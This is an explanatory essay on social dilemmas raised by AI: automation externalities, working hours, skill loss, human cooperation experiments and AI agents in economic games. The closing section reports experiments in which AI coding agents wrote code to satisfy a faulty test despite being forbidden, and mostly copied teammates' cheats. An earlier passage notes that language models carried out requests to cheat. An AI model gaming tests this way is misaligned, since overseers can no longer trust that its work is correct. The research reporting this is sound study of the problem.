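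Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation slightly, because they spend part of the money on the firms' products. In the example with integration costs, ten firms that gave workers half of their profits would automate 37% of their tasks instead of 38%. Even if they gave away all their profits, they would automate 33%, well above the best level of 20%. No firm would start such a scheme voluntarily, because it would get back only 8 cents in sales for each dollar it gave away.

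Retraining works better because it raises *η*. If workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap would close. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, since most of the extra spending would go to other firms.

Bargaining also falls short, which is a problem for Krier's hope that AI agents could settle such harms privately. A worker's agent might negotiate severance pay with the employer, but much of the loss falls on other firms, which take no part in that negotiation. The firms could negotiate with one another instead, but if five of the ten agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 30% of their tasks, still more than is best for all ten. Each would also gain by secretly automating more than it had promised, and rivals can't easily see how a firm organises its work.

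The one policy that closes the gap completely in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose:

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

In the example with integration costs, the tax is $18 per task, and it lowers the automated share from 38% to 20%. In the harsher example it is $54, which turns a gain of $34 into a loss of $20. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. But it would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move work abroad to avoid the tax. The right rate also depends on how much pay workers recover. If they end up earning more than before, the right policy in the model is a subsidy.

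### Where the money goes

The model's most pessimistic result holds only if spending disappears along with wages. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes a similar idea in a widely read scenario by Citrini Research, in which AI causes an economic crisis in 2028. He points out that every dollar of output is somebody's income. Owners spend part of their profits and save the rest, and their savings pay for investments such as data centres.

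In the ten-firm example, the $100 wage becomes $40 of savings for the firm and $60 of revenue for the AI supplier. In the basic model, neither amount returns to the ten firms. An extension lets owners spend their profits on the firms' products, but $40 can't replace $60 of lost sales. The two amounts together could, if the AI suppliers' $60 also returned as spending. The economists reply in part that a model of one industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. That is true, but spending that leaves one industry also often reaches another.

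Albrecht also expects people to find other work, even if AI becomes better than they are at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. For each unit of care it provides, AI gives up ten units of coding, while a person gives up only one, so less coding is lost when people provide the care. This argument shows that there will be work, but not that it will pay as well as the old jobs, and Albrecht accepts that some wages may fall. The paper that presents the automation model cites evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

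Falling prices could help as well. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that firms that produce more cheaply can cut prices, sell more and hire more people. He adds that AI could help people start businesses by doing the work of an accountant or a web programmer. The automation model leaves out both effects, because it assumes that non-wage spending is fixed and that the number of jobs can only fall.

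*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the same externality in a whole economy. Workers spend all their income, while the owners of capital save much of theirs. Labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that firms have not automated. If firms go from automating 40% of tasks to 45%, labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, and output has to grow by more than 9% for workers' total income to rise. If the government and the central bank do nothing, spending can fall so far that output shrinks even though productivity has risen.

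But the central bank can turn this slump into a boom by making borrowing cheaper. Firms then invest more, and in time output grows enough to raise workers' consumption despite their smaller share. Fornaro and Wolf see two limits. Keeping everyone employed requires wages to fall relative to prices, and since employers seldom cut wages in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. They recommend adding employment subsidies or labour tax cuts, which make workers cheaper to employ and give them more to spend.

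This result weakens the case that an automation tax is the only solution. The tax is the only policy in the first model that fully solves the problem, but that model has no central bank. If monetary policy and employment subsidies can restore the lost demand, layoffs need not leave the firms worse off, and the dilemma among them may disappear even though some workers still lose.

American tax law gives firms a different reason to automate too much. The effective tax rate is 25.5% on labour but only 5% on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). As a rough illustration, if taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, a firm saves money by replacing $100 of labour with $119 of software, both before tax. The firm gains, but it uses $119 of resources to save $100. Rajan would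 reduce this bias with a low initial tax on the AI tokens that firms use (the units of text by which providers bill them). Firms don't need to agree on anything for this to work, because the government created the distortion and can remove it.

### The American labour market in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Wages had risen by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. One month proves little, since monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

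These figures look more like the early phase in Fornaro and Wolf's model, in which automation brings weak hiring and high inflation together, than a collapse in demand. Unemployment was only 4.0%, and inflation of 3.7% is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of customers. But there are simpler explanations for the weak hiring. The labour force shrank by a million people over the year, and one economist whom Rainey quotes thinks hiring stalled because almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

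Young workers may be an exception. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found a largely stable labour market in April, while Stanford researchers found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. The damage so far is much narrower than the trap requires.

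Firms may not have automated enough yet. In May, only 20% of American firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in any part of their business, compared with 37% of those with at least 250, according to census figures cited by Chicago Booth Review. The automation model predicts the most excess automation in industries with many competing firms, and if those firms are small, many of them have hardly started automating.

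The clearest sign of a trap would be falling profits in industries that had just cut costs by laying off many workers. A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough to show one, because Fornaro and Wolf expect that in a boom as well as in a slump. Strong growth would not rule one out, since investment in data centres can raise output while other businesses lose customers. The economists suggest looking at profits in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. If profits rise there while displaced workers earn less, the layoffs are an ordinary externality that harms the workers but not the firms. That would be a reason to help the workers, but the firms would not want to be restrained.

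### Longer hours than anyone wants

Competition could also waste some of AI's benefits even when nobody loses a job. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes imagined that technical progress would bring a 15-hour week within a century, or about 780 hours a year. American output per hour grew about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but average working hours in the developed countries that Dasdan cites still ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 a year in 2024.

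Dasdan attributes this to firms using higher productivity to compete for customers. Each firm can keep its output the same and let its staff go home earlier on full pay, or keep its hours and sell more. Total revenue in the market is fixed, and each firm's share of it equals its share of output. Suppose ten equal firms divide $1,000 and each spends $20 on costs that depend on operating hours, such as energy. Productivity then rises by half. The table shows one firm's revenue minus those costs.

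| Own choice | Nine rivals cut hours | Nine rivals expand |
|---|---|---|
| Cut hours | $86.70 | $55.60 |
| Expand output | $122.90 | $80.00 |

Each firm expands, although if they all cut hours, they would all earn more and their workers would have more free time. Repeated dealings help less than in the earlier example of two AI companies. Even if the firms always noticed a rival's expansion and punished it by expanding forever, restraint would last only if the chance of another round were at least 84%.

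But Dasdan's model leaves out buyers, who get 50% more goods for the same money. Many of them are the same workers who forgo the free time. The firms do face a dilemma with one another, but the public may benefit from it, as it does when companies fail to keep their prices high. People may also work long hours because they prefer more income to more leisure. Dasdan cites research that attributes most of the difference between American and European working hours to labour rules that unions supported, which suggests that common rules can shorten hours. To find out whether people want such rules, researchers could ask workers how much pay they would give up for a shorter week, both if they alone worked less and if everyone did.

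### Skills and shared knowledge

A worker who lets AI diagnose every problem may forget how to do it. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models skill at handling unfamiliar problems as a stock *z* between 0 and 1. It grows when people work things out for themselves and decays when they don't. If *x* is the level of such exploratory work, then in Battu's main numerical example *z* changes at the rate

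4*xz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *x*)*z*.

The *z*² term makes skill hard to rebuild once it is nearly gone, because few mentors and good habits are left to learn from. The value of *x* is 0.85 minus 0.6 times the level of AI use, which ranges from 0 to 1. The results follow from these formulas.

| AI use | Level at which skill settles | Level below which skill collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
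| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0 | Any level |

Skill declines gradually at first, but once AI use reaches about 0.58, skill can no longer settle at any positive level. Cutting AI use may not be enough to reverse a collapse. A group whose skill had fallen to 0.2 would recover if it gave up AI entirely but not if it only cut its use to 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured where such a threshold lies for real workers.

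Much of this loss falls on the person who uses the AI, and that part is not an externality. The common cost is what others lose, such as advice to younger colleagues or published explanations. Battu assumes that users give this loss too little weight, which leads almost directly to excessive use. The model doesn't show that people are worse off than they would be without AI, so it describes an ordinary externality unless the shared loss exceeds the gains. The conclusion reverses for AI that encourages exploration, for instance by asking users for their own diagnosis before answering.

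Researchers could measure the private loss by giving long-term users unfamiliar problems to solve without AI. To measure the common cost, they would have to test whether colleagues who don't use AI also get worse when the people around them use it. The fall in hiring of young workers makes this research more urgent, because an employer pays to train a beginner whom a rival may later hire.

Checking the output of AI is more likely to be a true dilemma. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that delegating work to AI can suit each user while lowering the standards of knowledge that all of them share. In an invented example, ten colleagues each write a report that all ten rely on. Checking a report takes its author an hour. If a report goes unchecked, each of the ten, including the author, later loses 15 minutes to confusion. An author who doesn't check therefore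 saves an hour and loses only 15 minutes from that decision. But if nobody checks, each person saves an hour and loses two and a half.

Hila expects such habits to become locked in, and thinks stricter institutional norms could prevent this. An employer could test for the dilemma by recording how long checks take and how much time readers lose to errors the checks would have caught. If AI makes few enough errors, skipping the checks is efficient and there is no dilemma.

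In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a quick answer, but nobody else can find it later. The users who save time this way may also miss the public answers, so they face a social dilemma like the one in Koren and colleagues' model of open-source software.

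The size of the loss is less clear. Many of the missing posts may have repeated old questions, and a chatbot may answer the rest just as well. The decisive evidence would be about new problems, such as bugs in recently released software. If those now take longer to solve because fewer people post solutions, everyone could be worse off, even though each person saves time by using a chatbot.

### Variety

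AI can also make each piece of work better while making the pieces more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories. Some writers had no help, and others could get one or several story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer gains while the range of stories narrows.

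The experiment shows a private gain and a loss of variety, but not that the loss is larger. Someone who reads one story a month may be happy with a better one, while someone who reads fifty may get bored. The harm also falls mainly on readers. Writers would face a dilemma of their own only if the similarity of their stories reduced their readership or income so much that they would all prefer that nobody used AI.

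An experiment could test both possibilities by letting readers choose and pay for whole collections of stories, some written with AI and some without. If readers paid less for the AI-assisted collections despite rating their individual stories higher, and the writers earned less as a result, the writers would be in a social dilemma. If readers paid more for them, the gain in quality would outweigh the loss of variety, at least for those readers.

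## What makes people cooperate, and what the presence of AI changes

Experiments with people suggest that many contribute in a social dilemma even though each has a reason to hold back, but that contributions fade in most groups that have no way to punish free riding. If contributions didn't fade, AI developers and users might not need penalties.

### Why contributions decline

Most of the evidence comes from repeated public-goods games like the one described earlier. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 such experiments. Players began by contributing 40–60% of their tokens on average, but in the last round 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

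To find out why people cooperate, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. The students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to follow their stated plan, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. They played the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

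Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens but gave less and less as the others went above that. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others.

These habits are enough to cause a decline. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each conditional cooperator gives 10 tokens in the first round. After that, each gives either the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round or 90% of it.

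| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exact matchers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 90% | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Three exact matchers and a free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three who give 90% and a free rider | 10 | 6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The figures are each conditional cooperator's contribution. Here, a single free rider reduces contributions more than slight stinginess in everyone else does. The exact matchers never become more selfish, but they can respond only by withholding their own tokens, which also hurts the other matchers. If AI developers resembled these students, a group of five would have about an 83% chance of containing at least one free rider.

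### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter let 112 students punish specific group members. The students played in groups of four, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. One punishment point cost 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round, and if everyone knew that everyone was selfish, the threat of punishment would not be credible in any round.

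In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the final round was 3.2 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 18.2 with it. A player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others typically lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, the final-round averages were 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Players in the reshuffled groups had almost no chance of benefiting later from punishing someone, but they still punished free riders, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger.

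Punishment is expensive, though, and higher contributions don't always leave a group richer. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The best predictor of how well punishment worked was whether players could communicate.

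In an experiment published in 2006, Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under such a system (described in Gürerk, 2007, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*). They divided 84 people into populations of 12, who played for 30 rounds. In every round, each player joined either a group without sanctions or one whose members could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one.

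At first only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others because of heavy punishment. But 13% of all players both contributed generously and punished those who didn't. From the fifth round on, generous contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the group without them. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen sanctions. They contributed 19.4 tokens out of 20 on average and rarely punished anyone.

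Rewards were a poor substitute for punishment. When Gürerk offered a group with rewards but no punishment, its contributions started fairly high and then fell to low levels. In another version, players who were told beforehand how earlier groups had fared under punishment joined the punishing group more readily and wasted less on punishment. This suggests that a good track record can make sanctions easier to accept.

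Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The main results held up fully in five of them. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the group with sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group did not earn significantly more than players in the group without sanctions. The initial reluctance to join the group with sanctions did not reappear, as more than half of the players in every city chose it in the first round.

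This design is a poor guide to agreements on AI because players benefit only from the public good of the group they join. In a group of 12 where everyone contributes fully, each member earns 52 tokens a round. If one player could stay outside, contribute nothing and still get an equal share of the benefits, that player would earn about 69 and have no wish to join. Restraint that lowers the risk of a worldwide disaster benefits outsiders in this way. An agreement on AI would therefore have to offer its members something that outsiders can't get, or penalise outsiders as well.

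### When groups punish cooperators

People can also punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. In Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost no one except those who had contributed less than they had. In other cities, including Muscat and Athens, many also paid to punish people who had contributed as much as they had or more. When players could punish each other, the average contribution ranged across cities from 29% to 90% of the tokens.

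Revenge explains part of this. Players who were punished in one round spent more in the next on punishing people who had been at least as generous as they were. Herrmann and colleagues found that such punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. The comparison with states is loose, but rival states have no common court or police force. A government that punished another for reckless AI development might provoke retaliation instead of restraint.

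### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

In the games above, every token does some good. A catastrophe may instead do little harm until a group crosses a threshold, and enormous harm afterwards. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left; otherwise, they all risked losing it.

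A student who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with what each student could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Expected savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 90%, the students had a strong reason to make sure their group succeeded, yet half of the groups failed. Most failed narrowly, with the average fund at about €118. At a risk of 10%, which is close to what some heads of AI companies have said about an AI takeover, no group succeeded. But those students were right not to pay, because they could lose only twice what a fair share cost. A 10% risk would justify paying if the loss were more than ten times the cost of preventing it, as it would be if lives were at stake.

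The students in Milinski's experiment knew exactly how much they needed to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know the target. Groups of ten contributed chips, and each member lost €15 if the total fell short of 150. Groups that knew both numbers usually avoided the loss. They also usually avoided it when the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips.

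Uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, the last chip saves its contributor €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the contributor and €1.50 to the whole group. A chip costs €1, so each player does better by keeping it. To reverse this, the players would have to narrow the range to fewer than 15 chips.

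AI developers are in the worse of these positions, because nobody knows how capable or how poorly tested a model must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. People who argue about AI risk spend much of their effort on how bad a disaster would be. On this evidence, research into the point at which models become that dangerous would do more for voluntary cooperation, although it would have to be very precise.

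### Ostrom's communities

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes lasting cooperation outside the laboratory. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers draw lots for a starting place each September and then move one place along each day, so that everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Monitoring takes almost no effort, since the fisher assigned to a spot will chase off an intruder. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter.

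Ostrom also studied failures, including Turkish fisheries where several kinds of users competed for the same fish. She compared the cases and identified eight principles that long-lived institutions tend to share, but AI developers and users satisfy few of them.

| Ostrom's principle | Frontier developers | Individual users |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: few can afford to build the best models, but newcomers can appear | No: almost anyone can join |
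| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Not yet settled | Hard to achieve, because uses differ so much |
| Members help make the rules | Possible, because they are few | Mostly through employers, platforms and elections |
| Monitoring | Rivals can see releases but not most safety testing | Most use is private |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Companies can't fine one another | Some platforms and employers can impose them |
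| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Mainly courts, which are slow | Some platforms have appeals |
| Freedom to organise | Competition law limits agreements between companies | Largely yes |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | National rules, but no government above states | Local groups exist, with few links between them |

The main advantage AI developers have in cooperating is that there are few of them, but they are weakest at monitoring compliance. The communities Ostrom studied improved their rules by trial and error, often over generations, which can't work for a disaster that nobody survives.

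Users, by contrast, are far too numerous to watch one another, but many depend on a platform or an employer that can set limits. The preprint server's cap on submissions is one such limit.

### Suspicion of people who use AI

AI can affect cooperation even among people who don't use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. They told some participants that no one in their group was allowed to use AI, and told others that they weren't allowed to use it but some members of their group might. Each person then decided once how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a public good.

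The first group contributed 9.53 tokens on average, and the second group, whose partners might use AI, contributed 7.39, or 22% less. (The paper's figure of 29% is the difference divided by the smaller contribution.) The share of free riders was almost the same, at 12% and 13%, and most people in both groups were conditional cooperators. But people in the second group thought that others would consider a lower contribution appropriate, 6.61 tokens instead of 8.64, and felt less close to their partners. If AI made no difference, a gap in contributions at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the finding needs repeating.

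A second game resembled Polborn's contest, in which the least careful developer determines the risk. Each person chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project whose success depended on whoever put in the least. Effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4 when others might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help, because good advice would point everyone to the outcome that was best for all.

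Caution may have been sensible, because AI models can give conflicting advice about this game. When the researchers asked two models for advice 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 0 hours in 81 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours in 95. If three members followed Gemini's usual advice and the fourth followed ChatGPT's, the three would earn nothing and the fourth would earn 20 coins. If all four followed Gemini's, each would earn 32. In the public-goods game, ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 cases and Gemini in 43. A company that designs a popular assistant may therefore influence how much its users cooperate.

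People may become less suspicious once they see what their partners do. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people played a repeated public-goods game with a computer-controlled fourth player labelled as either a human or an AI. The label made no significant difference to cooperation, and people responded to how much the group contributed.

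Dvorak and colleagues (2025), whose work Atella-Suri and Kube summarise, found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that AI was making their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure. Requiring AI agents to identify themselves may therefore protect people from deception but also make them less cooperative.

### Letting an agent decide

Letting an artificial agent decide for them can make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used a game like Milinski's. Some people played it themselves, while others chose a ready-made agent or programmed one to play for them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) report in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that groups using agents reached the target significantly more often.

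The likely reason is that someone who programs an agent before the game begins is committed to a strategy and can't stop contributing in anger after a disappointing round. But the agents' owners ended up with very unequal earnings, which may be why most participants said they would rather play for themselves.

Han and colleagues review experiments in which people cooperated less with AI agents than with other people and exploited agents they expected to cooperate. This fits Hintze and Adami's simulations, in which agents that always contributed did not make the simulated people more generous.

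Delegating tasks to AI can also weaken the honesty that most agreements depend on. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested this by asking people to report die rolls and paying them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead chose a goal for an AI, on a scale from greatest accuracy to greatest profit, only 12–16% stayed honest. Choosing profit let them encourage cheating without explicitly asking for it. Language models were also more likely than human assistants to carry out explicit requests to cheat.

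The stakes were small, and reporting a die roll is much simpler than reporting on the safety of an AI model. But a manager could tell an AI agent to have a model ready by a certain date without telling it to skip a test. An agreement that relied on companies' own reports would be vulnerable to this, so inspectors would need to see the instructions companies gave their agents as well as the results.

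### From students to companies and states

Willingness to cooperate extends beyond students. *Homo cooperans*, a study published in *Science* in June 2026, tested 101,123 people in 125 countries. According to University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), each person could take $100, or take $70 and cooperate with a stranger from the same country. If both cooperated, the researchers gave $400 to the fight against climate change. Worldwide, 69% cooperated, but people expected only 47% of others to do so.

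Participants who were told that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem became more optimistic about others and more cooperative themselves. This supports the view that mistaken distrust prevents some cooperation. However, cooperating cost these people only $30, while a company that delays a model may lose customers for good.

Companies also differ from a random sample of the public. Their managers answer to investors, and those who lead the race to build AI may be there partly because they dislike holding back. On the other hand, players in most of these experiments were anonymous and couldn't communicate. Heads of AI companies know one another, can talk and expect to meet again, which should help them cooperate. States can talk too, but a new government may abandon the last one's promises.

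The percentages in these experiments therefore don't predict what companies or states will do. The patterns are more likely to carry over, at least where they don't depend on generosity. A company that cares only about its profits still has reason to stop holding back once a rival has gained an advantage by cheating, and to contribute less when nobody knows where the danger begins.

Of the things that make people cooperate, punishment out of anger is the least likely to carry over to companies. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students paid to punish free riders whom they would probably never meet again, and the rest of the group benefited. A company's board would ask what the company gained by paying, and each company would prefer that a rival paid instead. Companies would therefore probably have to fund an inspector or leave enforcement to a government.

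## How AI agents behave in social dilemmas, and which rules help

As people and companies let AI agents make more decisions for them, cooperation will depend more on how the agents treat one another. If agents cooperated on their own, they would need few rules. Researchers test whether they do by having language models play games much like those economists designed for people. Results vary between models, and models change quickly, so experiments on models released before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest.

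### The first experiments

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five AI agents in charge of a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, each can collect 120 tons in a year, but if each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left.

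The simulation, called GovSim, also includes a pasture and a river that work in the same way. Most of the 15 models never made a resource last 12 months, and several used it up in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus in 47%. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

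Piatti and colleagues blame most of the failures on poor foresight. Even a selfish agent earns more over a year if the fish in the lake survive, so better reasoning might help in this game, though it may hurt in others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game adapted from Gürerk's experiment with people. As in that experiment, the agents chose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. The o1 and o3-mini models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

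| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |

Llama contributed about as much as the people in the original experiment, while o1-mini mostly free-rode, explaining that this would maximise its own payoff. But the paper's title overstates the case against reasoning. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, although the researchers ran the high-effort version only once. Reasoning models also differ from the others in other aspects of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

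All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people mostly punished. Gürerk had found that human contributions fell to low levels when players could only reward each other. Llama's contributions stayed high with almost no punishment, so a rule that allows only rewards may work with agents even though it fails with people.

Human contributions also tend to decline from round to round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024, stayed flat or rose. This was true even in the final round, when a selfish player has nothing left to gain from a good reputation. In a benchmark of 25 models that Teo cites, however, cooperation collapsed in the last round. Cooperation also varied 48-fold between those models, so an average for "AI agents" is not very informative.

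### Newer models defect unless the payoffs change

In games played only once, newer models behave much as theory predicts for selfish players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including some of Google's Gemini 3 series, in four social dilemmas. All six defected throughout, whether or not they were reasoning models. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

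Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. Players met the same partner repeatedly, met new partners whose records they could see, could use a mediator, or could sign a contract.

A mediator is a program that decides for any player who asks it to, and everyone knows in advance what it will do. Suppose it cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. A player whose partner uses the mediator gets 2 by using it too and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't use it, using it gives the same result as defecting. So using the mediator is never worse than defecting, much as with Tennenholtz's matching program.

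A contract makes players pay based on what they do. Suppose it requires a player who defects alone to pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when partners kept changing. These mechanisms worked even better in a simulated population where successful models became more common. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. This is encouraging because agents don't have to be generous for such rules to work, though someone has to enforce the contracts.

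Agents may also cooperate with others like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that all the newer models it tested defected almost every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers gave them a similarity score for the other player, six models switched to full cooperation at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%.

This can be rational if a model treats the score as the chance that the other player will make the same choice. With the payoffs from CoopEval and a similarity of *x*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*x* and defecting 3 − 2*x*, so cooperation is better when *x* is above 75%. Some philosophers would object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. There is also a practical problem, because the researchers supplied the score, whereas a rival in a market would have good reason to exaggerate how similar it was.

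### Cheating spreads from agent to agent

Agents may stop following a rule when they see others break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

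Many of the agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs. The record usually showed whether each program had been accepted or rejected. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
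| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat cheated too. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. This may be because agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Deleting cheats from the record might therefore work better than rejecting them, but Vaid has not tested this.

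Agents sometimes cheated without an example to follow. When they were also told that a program would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 44% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has also passed hidden tests.

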